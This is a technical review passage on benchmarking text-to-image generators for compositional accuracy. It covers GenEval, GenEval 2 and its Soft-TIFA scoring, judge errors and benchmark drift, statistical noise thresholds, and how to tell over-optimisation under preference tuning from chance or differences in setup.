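VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and the score is the VQA model's probability for "yes". This avoids the risk that a language model leaves something out when it writes the questions. But a score of 0.6 doesn't show whether the count or the colour was wrong, and the model may still give a high probability to an image with one cup too many.

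DPG-Bench uses question answering to score images generated from long, detailed scene descriptions. Its scores, out of 100, are close together and can rank generators differently from GenEval. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports that FLUX.1-dev scores 0.66 on GenEval and the newer FLUX.2-Klein-Base-4B scores 0.78, with its largest gain on position (0.53 against 0.22). On DPG-Bench the older model is slightly ahead, 83.8 to 83.0. Preserved "prompt following" on DPG-Bench after tuning is therefore weak evidence of preserved spatial accuracy.

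Neither benchmark is a good test of image quality. *DynEval* (2026) reports that both GenEval and DPG-Bench often give high scores to distorted images that people rate poorly. This is partly desirable, because compositional accuracy excludes quality by definition, but it means a high score doesn't show that people would accept the image.

### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 because the best generators were already close to the maximum score on the original. Its 800 prompts are also made from templates, but each combines 3 to 10 elements, with 100 prompts at each length. An element (they call it an atom) is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. The words "a" and "and" don't count. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five elements, and the running example would have six.

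The vocabulary is also wider, with 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, and 18 attributes that include materials and patterns. Counts go up to seven. The relations include "in front of", "behind" and three verbs, such as "chasing".

The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, has one question for each element. The questions come from templates, so none can go missing as they can in TIFA. A VQA model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers each question, and the program records the probability p that it gives to the correct answer. For a prompt with N elements there are two ways to combine these probabilities:

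arithmetic mean = (p_1 + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p_1 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of elements the generator got right. The geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole image is correct, because one very low probability pulls it down sharply. The benchmark score is the ordinary average of either mean over all prompts.

Kamath and colleagues give the example of an image that FLUX.1-dev made for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", a prompt with seven elements. The VQA model gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct answer on five of them, but 0.00000008 to "four" bicycles and 0.00000005 to "three" cows. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, since five of the seven elements are right. The geometric mean is 0.01.

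The geometric mean penalizes an error less when the judge is unsure. If six elements have a probability of 0.99 and the count has 0.05, the count is probably wrong, but the geometric mean is still 0.65. The penalty also shrinks as prompts get longer. If every other element has a probability of 1, a single 0.05 gives a geometric mean of 0.37 for a prompt with three elements and 0.74 for one with ten, although both images are probably wrong.

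The geometric mean therefore tends to be higher than the share of correct images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one of the strongest generators in the study, scored 44.6 by this measure, but people judged only 31.0% of its images fully correct. For FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 21.1 and 15.3%.

Soft-TIFA is better at ranking images than at estimating how many are right. Kamath and colleagues measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. People judged which images were correct. Random guessing would give 50%. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, all using the same VQA model. Much of the lead over VQAScore came from images whose prompts a language model had expanded with extra detail before generation. On images made from the original prompts, the lead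 was smaller, at 94.2% to 93.5%.

Verbs are a known weakness of Soft-TIFA. Averaged over the four generators that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art, people accepted 65.0% of the verb relations, while Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4%. Soft-TIFA also has no question about "a", because it doesn't treat the word as an element, so a second sheep in the picture of the jumping pigs would not directly lower the score.

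### Why long prompts are hard

In the human study, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts had the highest share of fully correct images, at 35.8%. People judged 85.3% of the individual elements in its images correct, but most of the images had at least one element wrong.

Multiplication explains most of this. If a generator gets each element right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three elements right 0.9³ = 73% of the time. For seven elements this falls to 0.9⁷ = 48%, and for ten to 35%. The same calculation with Qwen-Image's 85.3%, averaged over lengths from 3 to 10, gives 38%, close to what people found.

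The independence assumption seems to fail for the longest prompts. Without expanded prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of elements right. If each element had that chance independently, 60% of images would be correct at three elements and 18% at ten. The actual figures were 58% and 4%. Each is based on only 50 images, but the gap at ten elements is large and suggests that individual elements get harder to draw as a scene includes more of them.

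Many of the errors are in counting and position. Qwen-Image drew 99% of the requested objects and 86% of the attributes, but it got only 70% of the counts and 60% of the positions right. If preference tuning lowered its counting accuracy even slightly, its expected score would fall on every long prompt that contains a number. GenEval 2 should therefore be more sensitive to such a loss than the original GenEval, which never combines a count with other requirements.

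### Scores from 2026

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores out of 100 on both versions of GenEval for three recent generators, before any further tuning. The GenEval 2 scores are geometric means on 400 of the 800 prompts, with a different model, InternVL3.5-38B, as a second judge.

| Generator | GenEval | GenEval 2, usual judge | GenEval 2, second judge |
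|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 73.9 | 33.9 | 50.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-4B | 76.4 | 23.5 | 40.9 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 67.3 | 19.6 | 35.4 |

FLUX.2-klein leads on GenEval's short prompts but scores ten points below Qwen-Image-2512 on GenEval 2. GenEval 2's two judges rank the generators in the same order, but the second's scores are about 16 points higher. A GenEval 2 score therefore means little without the judge's name, and a comparison before and after tuning has to use the same judge.

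Li and colleagues then trained the generators to fix errors that a vision-language model had found in their images. The training signal comes from the prompt's requirements, so this isn't preference tuning, but it shows how much each benchmark's scores change when composition improves. Qwen-Image-2512 rose by 11.4 points on GenEval 2 and by 3.4 on GenEval. In a separate run with different training prompts, its score rose from 31.8 to 49.0 on the full set of 800 prompts. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 35.8% from the human study, which is a share of correct images.

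The same work also shows that a generator's style can change drastically without GenEval 2 detecting it. In one test, Li and colleagues told the vision-language model to add warm sunset light to every correction it wrote. With one of the older training methods, Qwen-Image-2512 learned to put sunsets in more than 80% of its images, whatever the prompt, and its GenEval 2 score still rose from 31.8 to 37.6, because Soft-TIFA has no questions about lighting that the prompt didn't request. Preference tuning may also cause such changes in style.

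| Benchmark or method | What it checks | Judge | Unit of score | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Objects, counts up to four, colours and positions, in short prompts | Mask2Former detector and CLIP colour classifier | Share of images fully correct, averaged over six categories | Extra objects outside the counting category; requirements in combination |
| T2I-CompBench++ | Attributes, positions, counts, other relations and complex prompts | BLIP, UniDet and CLIP, depending on the category | Partial credit from 0 to 1, on a different scale in each category | Shape, where scores track people's ratings poorly |
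| TIFA and DSG | Whatever the questions cover | VQA model | Share of questions answered as expected | One serious error costs little in a long prompt; TIFA's questions may also miss part of it |
| VQAScore | The prompt as a whole | VQA model | Probability of "yes" | Which requirement failed |
| DPG-Bench | Long, detailed prompts | VQA model | Score out of 100 | Distorted images can score highly |
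| GenEval 2 | Prompts of 3 to 10 elements, with counts up to seven | Qwen3-VL-8B, through Soft-TIFA | Mean probability of the correct answers, arithmetic or geometric | Verbs; changes of style that the prompt didn't request |

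## When the automatic score misjudges the picture

In 2023, GenEval's results matched human judgements 83% of the time. Generators have changed a great deal since then, but GenEval still uses the same object detector and colour classifier. Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for the growing gap between a fixed automatic scorer and human judgement, and in December 2025 they published a large study of how far GenEval had drifted.

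### The 2025 re-audit

The study covers eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each made one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, and six of them made a second set from longer, rewritten prompts. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, yes or no, which gave 23,226 annotations. The majority answer decided, and all three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

The table gives the scores out of 100 for the original prompts. The last column comes from unrounded scores.

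| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Human minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

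GenEval's scores were about right for the two oldest generators and far too low for the newest. The error is large compared with the gains of 2 to 3 points that papers often report, and it changes the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 3.4 points below Bagel on GenEval but 5.4 points above it when people judge the images.

Some of this growth would happen even if the detector's error rates stayed the same, because a better generator makes more correct images that the detector can fail by mistake. But that doesn't explain the difference between Gemini and Qwen-Image. People scored the two almost equally, yet GenEval scored Gemini 17.7 points too low and Qwen-Image 11.0 points too low, so it almost certainly failed a larger share of Gemini's correct images.

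Human scores may also depend on what annotators are asked. Ghosh and colleagues found that people scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 seven points higher than GenEval did, but people in the re-audit scored it slightly lower than GenEval. The two studies used different images and different questions. Ghosh and colleagues had annotators report objects, counts, colours and positions, and also rate the overall match from 1 to 4. Annotators in the re-audit only answered yes or no to whether the image matched the prompt.

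### Where the errors come from

GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, where a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, Bagel drew a dining table that didn't look like this, and the detector labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86, so a correct image failed. In another, Bagel correctly placed a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. They suspect this happened because COCO's toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands, while its birds are often in the sky. GenEval pairs objects at random, so many of its prompts describe odd scenes like this one. Weak generators fail these prompts anyway, so the detector's errors mostly lower the scores of generators that draw the scenes correctly.

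The position rule can also mark correct images as wrong. In a good picture of a suitcase under a table, the two objects' bounding boxes overlap heavily, and their centres may be too close to satisfy the rule. Other errors, known since 2023, include colour errors on objects with holes and detection errors in clip art and other stylised images.

### How tuning can change the error

All these errors depend on how an image looks, which preference tuning changes. Tuning may alter the lighting, viewpoint, style or amount of clutter. The judge may therefore make different errors on images from a base model and its tuned version. The difference between their scores would then reflect both a change in the model's accuracy and a change in the judge's errors.

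Let a be the true share of correct images, s the share of correct images that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong images that it passes. The reported score is then

a · s + (1 − a) · f

Suppose 700 of a base model's 1,000 images are correct. The judge passes 90% of the correct images and 10% of the wrong ones, which is 630 + 30 = 660 images, so the reported score is 66%. After tuning, 720 images are correct, but they are more stylised and the judge passes only 85% of them. It still passes 10% of the wrong ones, so the total is 612 + 28 = 640 and the score is 64%. The reported score has fallen by two points even though true accuracy has risen by two. If tuning instead made objects easier to detect, the score could rise while accuracy fell.

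Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured s and f separately for SD3.5-Medium and a version of it trained on GenEval's own checks, which isn't preference tuning. For each of 398 prompts, people judged one image from each model without knowing which model had made it. A detector-based judge similar to GenEval passed 89.7% of the tuned model's correct images but only 78.9% of the base model's. As a result, its scores put the tuned model 10.8 points ahead, while human judgments put it 5.5 points ahead. GenEval's official code was also uneven between the two models on the prompts with objects GenEval covers.

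Most of the unevenness was on prompts that name colours, and it remained when Bhatnagar replaced the colour classifier with one trained elsewhere. Larger objects are easier to detect, but that doesn't explain the unevenness either, because the tuned model drew smaller objects on average.

Even a programming detail can affect two models' scores differently. The GenEval code used in the tuning passes images to the detector with the red and blue channels swapped. With the official code, the base model's score rises from 0.651 to 0.680, while the tuned model's barely changes, from 0.933 to 0.935. The swap therefore makes the gain from tuning look almost three points larger.

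This evidence has limits. Training on GenEval's checks probably pushes a generator towards images that are easy for a detector, which a preference reward doesn't necessarily do. The base model's images were also unusual, because a vision-language model had picked each one from 16 candidates.

*DefaultShift* (2026) audited a different kind of change, comparing a reference generator with two accelerated versions, Turbo and LCM. It found no clear effect on the accuracy of automatic colour labels. In clear cases, these matched human labels 93.3% of the time for the reference images, 89.5% for Turbo and 90.7% for LCM. But the audit covered only 300 images, and the 95% interval for the gap between the reference and Turbo runs from −4.6 to 12.0 points, which includes zero but also a gap as large as Bhatnagar's.

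Preference scores are also affected by how an image looks. *Guidance Matters* (2026) changed only the colour saturation of 20 real photographs, and for most of them the preference scores tended to rise with saturation. The paper didn't test GenEval, so whether saturation affects GenEval's results remains an open question.

Preference tuning may change the judge's error, but this has not been established as the explanation for any particular loss or gain. People could check directly by counting objects and judging positions in images from a base model and from the same model after training on a preference reward. No published study seems to do this, although one could easily go unnoticed in a literature this large.

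The closest studies asked people to judge the match to the prompt as a whole. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) tuned a generator on HPSv2 and asked people which of two images was more consistent with the text. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) had trained annotators rate FLUX.1-dev and several reward-tuned versions on text-image alignment, using four grades from excellent to fail. A rater in either study might overlook an extra cup, or notice it and still judge the image a good match. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) is even less informative about composition, because its 30 annotators cast a single vote for quality and prompt match together.

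In other studies, people did see better prompt match after tuning, but the tuning had targeted prompt match. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) reports better alignment on counts, colours and backgrounds after training on people's good-or-bad labels for those same things. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) used a reward designed to measure text match. Annotators found that, after reinforcement learning with this reward, the images matched their prompts much better but looked worse. This is the reverse of the feared trade-off, in which images look better but match their prompts less accurately.

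### Rewritten prompts and saturation

Many recent generators come with prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands a short prompt before the generator receives it. For example, "A photo of two backpacks" becomes a paragraph describing a black backpack and a navy one side by side on a wooden floor. The judge still checks the image against the original prompt.

Rewriting the prompts raised FLUX.1-dev's human score from 73.1 to 95.3 without any change to the model's weights. If a tuned generator is tested with rewritten prompts and its base model is tested without them, tuning could appear to add more than 20 points that came entirely from the rewriting.

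With rewritten prompts, the four generators with the highest human scores in the re-audit did as follows.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Bagel | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 82.1 | 96.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 79.6 | 95.3 |

The human scores for the four generators are within 1.9 points of each other. With one image for each of 553 prompts, chance alone can move a score near 95 by almost two points either way, so the human scores barely separate them. Their GenEval scores span 7.6 points, and the generator with the highest GenEval score has the lowest human score. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is saturated, meaning strong generators already get nearly all of its prompts right.

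When a benchmark is saturated, a higher score may not reflect a better model. GenEval marks 17.9% of Gemini's images from rewritten prompts as incorrect, but human raters mark only 3.3% as incorrect. If further tuning raised the GenEval score by ten points, at least two thirds of the rise would have to come from images that GenEval wrongly failed before the tuning or wrongly passed after it. The score could still show a real loss, because it has plenty of room to fall.

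The base models in most tuning experiments are weaker than this. On the original prompts, people accepted 56.6% of SDXL's images and 73.1% of FLUX.1-dev's, so GenEval can still measure a true gain in either model. For these models, the judge's errors are a bigger problem than the benchmark's ceiling.

Harder prompts, such as those in GenEval 2, are one remedy for saturation. In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026), a multimodal language model writes the prompts during the test, adding an object, attribute or relation each time. Twenty such prompts closely reproduced the official rankings of eight generators on three benchmarks, including GenEval. However, agreement with GenEval's ranking is weak evidence of accuracy where that ranking differs from people's.

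### A check by hand

A blind human count of the correct images in a few hundred pairs can show whether a reported loss is real. Both generators should receive the same prompts, rewritten in the same way or not at all. Starting both from the same noise should also reduce chance differences between the images, since the noise strongly influences layout. The images should appear in random order without the model's name, and the same annotator should judge both images in a pair, so that a strict annotator is strict with both models.

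Annotators should be asked separately whether an image matches its prompt and whether it is of good quality. Kamath and colleagues needed only the first answer but asked both questions to help annotators keep the two apart. In one of their examples, an image for "two dogs" shows two dogs, one of which has two faces, so it matches the prompt but is of poor quality. The separation matters even more after preference tuning, because an annotator who gives one overall verdict may excuse a wrong count in a beautiful picture. *Pixel-Space Post-Training of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) went further and used a separate task for each. At least five people answered yes-or-no questions about each prompt's contents, and annotators compared visual appeal in side-by-side pairs.

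A checklist also makes it harder to miss an error. Bhatnagar's labellers marked each statement, such as "the laptop is green", as true or false, and an image was correct only if every statement was true. They still needed written rules for unclear cases, such as counting a partly hidden object but not a reflection. Two labellers' agreement on one set of difficult images rose from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.92 after they received such rules, though they knew by then that these images were disputed. But agreement is often only moderate. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 annotators answered one yes-or-no question per object and per statement for 600 images, and their kappa was 0.66.

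Hiding the model's name may not blind the labeller if preference tuning has given the images a recognisable look. Bhatnagar checked for this by asking a labeller to guess which model had made each of 48 images. The labeller got 20 right, no better than chance. A labeller might do better with a preference-tuned generator whose images have a characteristic glow, so the audit should report the result of this test.

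The audit can detect smaller changes when it has more pairs. In Bhatnagar's first check, people gave the two images different verdicts on 96 of the 398 prompts. The tuned model was right on 59 of these and the base model on 37, so the difference is (59 − 37) / 398, or 5.5 percentage points. Its standard error is about √96 / 398, or 2.5 points, so a five-point difference is just detectable. If the same share of pairs disagreed, detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,400 pairs. An earlier comparison on only 80 prompts put the gap at 1.3 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 8.8.

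The audit also needs enough prompts of each type, because the overall average doesn't show how results differ between types. People put the tuned model about 37 points ahead on prompts that asked for a position, but 18 points behind on prompts that asked for two kinds of object with a count for each.

The labels have a further use, because they give estimates of s and f for each model. The formula for the reported score can then be turned round:

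a = (reported score − f) / (s − f)

For the tuned model in the invented case, this gives (0.64 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.72, the true accuracy. An auditor can apply the correction to the whole benchmark if the labelled images are a random sample of it. The result will still be uncertain, because s and f are estimated from only a few hundred images.

A second automatic judge of a different kind is useful. If the first is a detector, the second can be a vision-language model that answers questions about the image. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best such model had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, compared with 0.28 for CLIPScore. But those images came from old generators, and these judges also become less reliable on newer ones. Kamath and colleagues found that VQAScore agreed less well with people on generators released after the model that answers its questions. Scoring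 each element separately, as Soft-TIFA does, reduced this decline.

The second judge can also make more errors for one model than the other. Bhatnagar's vision-language judge passed 95.0% of the correct images from both models, but it passed 34.7% of the base model's wrong images and only 18.8% of the tuned model's. It therefore scored the base model 0.5 points above the tuned model, while the detector scored it 10.8 points below on the same images. The judge probably passed more of the base model's wrong images partly because another vision-language model had picked that model's images, so the wrong ones tended to have errors that such models miss. When two judges disagree this much, the models have to be compared by the human count.

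## How to tell over-optimisation from chance and from differences in setup

Even a perfect judge would give the same generator a slightly different score each time, because every image starts from fresh noise. An apparent loss after tuning may therefore be chance, or it may come from different sampling settings or one unlucky training run. Chance is the first thing to rule out, because that takes only the published scores and some arithmetic, while the later checks need new images or training runs.

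### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a generator gets a share p of its images right in one GenEval category, and the benchmark scores n images. If the images are independent, the standard error of the measured share, which is its typical distance from the generator's long-run rate, is

√( p · (1 − p) / n )

GenEval's overall score is the plain average of six category scores. The variances of independent scores add up, and dividing a sum by 6 divides its variance by 36, so

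SE = (1/6) · √( p_1(1 − p_1)/n_1 + … + p_6(1 − p_6)/n_6 )

The table applies this to the rates Ghosh and colleagues measured for SDXL with four images per prompt. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Category | Images | Share correct | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 320 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Two object | 396 | 0.74 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
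| Counting | 320 | 0.39 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Colours | 376 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Position | 400 | 0.15 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Attribute binding | 400 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Overall | 2,212 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two runs that passes a 95% test. Both runs have error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single run, or 1.15 points for the overall score. The threshold is 1.96 times that, about 2.3 points. If tuning changed nothing, a larger difference would still appear in about one comparison in twenty. With one image per prompt instead of four, every standard error doubles, and the overall threshold rises to 4.5 points.

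Ghosh and colleagues also ran the benchmark with different random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.01 in the overall score. The calculated 0.8 points, or 0.008, rounds to the same figure.

The 2.3-point threshold works for most base models in this literature. The same calculation gives 2.1 points for SD-1.5 and 2.4 for SD3.5-Medium. The threshold is smaller near the top of the scale, where p · (1 − p) is small, and falls to about 1.2 points for a generator that scores 0.95.

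A difference small enough to be chance doesn't show that tuning preserved compositional accuracy. If tuning truly lowered SDXL's score by 2.3 points, a single comparison would miss the loss half the time. Only a true loss of 3.2 points or more would show up in at least 80% of comparisons. Detecting a one-point loss equally reliably would take about 42 images per prompt. Losses in single categories are even harder to detect. In counting, the noisiest of the six, a five-point loss could go undetected in one run of the benchmark.

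### Old prompts and new prompts

The formula treats all images as independent, but the four images for one prompt tend to succeed or fail together because some prompts are harder than others. How much this matters depends on what the comparison is for.

If the aim is to measure performance on GenEval's own 553 prompts, the formula overstates the error, because only the noise varies between runs, while some of the variance p · (1 − p) comes from fixed differences between prompts. If the aim is to predict performance on new prompts of the same kind, the formula understates the error, because the choice of prompts is another source of error.

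Let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. With four images per prompt, the correct variance is the formula's variance times 1 − ρ for the old prompts and times 1 + 3ρ for new ones. If ρ is 0.5 in every category, SDXL's overall standard error is 0.6 points on the old prompts and 1.3 on new ones. If ρ is 1, each prompt either always passes or always fails, so the standard error on the old prompts is zero. On new prompts it is 1.6 points, because four images of a prompt then give no more information than one.

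Preference tuning can push ρ towards 1. Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-Medium on PickScore without a KL penalty and found that different seeds gave nearly identical images. A generator like this gets almost the same GenEval score every time, but that consistency overstates how precisely the score estimates accuracy on new prompts, because its 2,212 images provide little more information than 553 would.

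A paired comparison subtracts the base model's share of correct images from the tuned model's for each prompt. This removes much of the uncertainty that comes from prompts, because hard prompts lower both shares and their difficulty largely cancels. The average of these differences is the change in the category score, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If tuning has no effect and ρ is 0.5, the paired threshold for the overall score is about 1.6 points instead of 2.3. The 2.3-point threshold applies when readers have only the published averages.

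Another way to estimate the uncertainty is to bootstrap by prompt. A program draws 80 prompts at random from the benchmark's 80 single-object prompts, allowing repeats, then 99 from the 99 two-object prompts, and so on. Each draw includes all of the prompt's images from both models. The program computes the difference in overall score, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing single images instead would break up groups that succeed or fail together, which would make the interval too narrow for new prompts. Xu and colleagues plot intervals of this kind for preference scores on 500 prompts, but not for their GenEval scores.

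### False alarms

A 95% test gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. Testing all six categories raises the chance of at least one false alarm to 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Xu and colleagues compare five tuned versions of SDXL with the base model, which makes 30 category comparisons. Even if none of the five methods had an effect, one or two of these differences would probably be statistically significant, and someone looking for a drop in composition would often find one.

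The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For SDXL, the threshold for the counting category then rises from 7.6 points to 10.2 with six comparisons and to 12.1 with 30. These thresholds are so strict that most real losses would fall below them. It is usually better to name the category of interest before looking at the scores, or to generate fresh images for the category that fell and check whether its score falls again.

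### The same model in different papers

Many papers take the base model's score from an earlier paper, which can create an apparent loss or hide a real one. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists two very different scores for the same untuned model. The table gives GenEval scores for three generators before any preference tuning.

| Base model | GenEval score | Where it appears | Setup |
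|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.535 | Kamath and colleagues | Original prompts |
| SDXL | 0.55 | Ghosh and colleagues | The model's default settings |
| SDXL | 0.578 | Xu and colleagues | DDIM sampler, 50 steps, guidance 9.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.629 | Kamath and colleagues | Original prompts |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | Liu and colleagues | Copied from earlier work |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.796 | Kamath and colleagues | Rewritten prompts |
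| SD3.5-Medium | 0.24 | Zheng and colleagues | No guidance |
| SD3.5-Medium | 0.63 | Zheng and colleagues | With guidance |

Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. The printed SDXL scores from Ghosh and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues differ by 2.8 points. However, Ghosh and colleagues' six category rates average 0.557, so their unrounded overall score was probably close to 0.555. That makes the gap about 2.3 points, which is about equal to the yardstick, and no single category differs by more than its own threshold.

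Kamath and colleagues' SDXL score is 4.3 points below Xu and colleagues'. If it came from one image per prompt, as their human scores did, the threshold for this comparison is 3.6 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. However, this is the widest of three gaps, and picking the widest makes it more likely that chance would produce one above the threshold. The two FLUX.1-dev scores on original prompts differ by 3.1 points, which is within the range expected from chance if Kamath and colleagues scored one image per prompt, but not if they scored four.

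**Guidance** has the largest effect in the table. Most generators use classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference between them:

v = v_empty + w · (v_prompt − v_empty)

A guidance scale of w = 1 means no guidance, and larger values push the image harder towards the prompt. For SD3.5-Medium, turning guidance on raises the GenEval score by 39 points, about 16 times the threshold for chance. A tuned version that scored 0.50 would look 13 points worse than the baseline with guidance and 26 points better than the baseline without it.

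Using the same guidance setting for the tuned and base models may not make the comparison fully fair. Zheng and colleagues tuned SD3.5-Medium without guidance and found that it soon overtook the guided base model, which suggests that tuning can partly replace guidance. A tuned model might therefore do best at a lower guidance setting than its base. Scoring both models at several settings would show whether an apparent loss is only a shift in the best setting.

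**The sampler and the number of steps**, like guidance, may help explain the disagreement over SDXL. Ghosh and colleagues kept the default sampler, while Xu and colleagues chose DDIM, but neither group changed one setting at a time, so the cause is unknown. Steps can also differ within one project. Liu and colleagues generate images in 10 steps during training and 40 during testing, so a score from images made during training is not comparable with a base model's score at 40 steps.

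**Resolution** is unlikely to explain the difference in SDXL results, since both groups seem to have used its standard size of 1024 by 1024 pixels. But Zheng and colleagues' results table lists SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 1024 by 1024 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 by 512, so differences between Medium and the other two may partly reflect resolution.

**Prompt handling** matters a great deal if it includes rewriting, which adds 16.7 points to FLUX.1-dev's automatic score. The program can also cut off a rewritten prompt without the user noticing, because one of FLUX.1-dev's text encoders, a CLIP model, reads only the first 77 tokens. Smaller wording changes seem harmless. In preliminary tests, Ghosh and colleagues saw no improvement from dropping "a photo of" or adding a general list of things to avoid.

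The scoring code can differ too. As the previous section described, swapping two colour channels moves an untuned SD3.5-Medium by almost three points.

Agreement between papers can also be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all report 0.55 for SDXL, but Liu and colleagues copied their figure and Zheng and colleagues probably did the same, so the three papers seem to contain only one measurement.

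Readers can also check the setup using a score's decimals. A category score is the number of correct images divided by the total, so with 320 counting images it has to be a multiple of 1/320. Xu and colleagues give their tuned SDXL a counting score of 0.4920, but the nearest possible scores are 0.4906, for 157 correct images, and 0.4938, for 158. The figure may be an average over several runs or an error, but it can't be the score for a single set of 320 images.

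The only valid comparison is between a tuned model and the model its tuning started from, with both scored by the same people in the same run, using the same prompts, starting noise, sampling settings and code. Xu and colleagues' SD-1.5 run started from a checkpoint that someone had already fine-tuned on preferred images. Plain SD-1.5 scored 0.438, that checkpoint 0.488, and the final model 0.509. So 5.0 of the 7.1 points gained over SD-1.5 came before their preference training began, and the remaining 2.1 fall just short of the yardstick.

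Even a careful paper may measure preference and composition under different conditions. Xu and colleagues used 30 steps and guidance of 7.5 for their main preference scores, but 50 steps and guidance of 9.0 for GenEval. Each comparison between models is fair, because every model had the same settings on a given benchmark. But the preference and GenEval scores come from different settings, so they don't show exactly how much compositional accuracy a model loses for a given gain in preference.

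### One checkpoint is one training run

Preference tuning is partly random. The order of the training pairs and the noise added to them can change from run to run, and in reinforcement learning the images the generator makes for its own training also change. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore differ in compositional accuracy, and scoring more images from one checkpoint does not measure that difference.

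Let τ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs. For one tuned checkpoint and its base, the standard error of the difference becomes

√( 2 · 0.8² + τ² )

in percentage points. If τ is 1 point, the threshold rises from 2.3 points to about 3.0, and if τ is 2 points, it rises to about 4.5. This extra uncertainty matters only for some claims. A company choosing between a base model and one released checkpoint can ignore τ, because it will use that exact checkpoint. Someone who says that Diffusion-DPO harms counting is making a claim about a method, and that takes several training runs.

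Most papers report one checkpoint per method, which is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Xu and colleagues are a partial exception. In their main comparison on SDXL, their method, ToPO, has a PickScore 0.006 higher than a released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint. They then trained both methods three times, giving each pair of runs the same starting model, data order and number of updates, and Diffusion-DPO was ahead by 0.032 on average. That lead is about twice its standard error. With only three pairs, it would have to be 4.3 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, so neither method is clearly ahead.

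They repeated only the preference, aesthetic and CLIP scores this way, not GenEval. Their single runs still give a rough idea of how much GenEval scores can vary. They trained eleven versions of ToPO on SD-1.5: the full method and ten with one part removed or one setting changed. The GenEval scores range from 0.471 to 0.509, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with the 0.8 predicted by the sampling formula. The extra spread could come from the changes to the method, randomness in training, or both. This suggests that τ may be modest for short runs on preference pairs, but it is not evidence about reinforcement learning, where runs are often much longer.

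### The pattern that marks over-optimisation

A loss that passes these checks is real, but it may not be over-optimisation. Identifying over-optimisation requires knowing what happened during training, which can't be learned by comparing only the base model and the finished checkpoint.

Evidence of over-optimisation has to come from tracking scores within a single training run. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and scores each one on compositional accuracy and on the reward used in training, with the same prompts and starting noise each time. If the model is being over-optimised, the reward keeps rising while compositional accuracy levels off and then drops by more than chance variation would explain. Xu and colleagues scored an SD-1.5 run every 100 updates, but their curves show only preference scores, so they can't show whether compositional accuracy fell.

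Measuring the drop from the highest point of the curve exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints with exactly the same true accuracy, and each is scored on its own set of images. The best score will be more than 2.3 points above the last in about 13% of such runs. The solution is to use the first set of images to identify the peak, and a second set, made from new noise, to measure how far the final checkpoint is below it.

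A fall in compositional accuracy indicates over-optimisation only if the reward is still rising. If both fall together, the training has become unstable. Zheng and colleagues saw this when they always used the newest version of their generator to make the next batch of training images. The reward rose quickly at first, but training this way was prone to collapse. Readers couldn't distinguish such a collapse from over-optimisation in a table of final scores unless the table included the reward.

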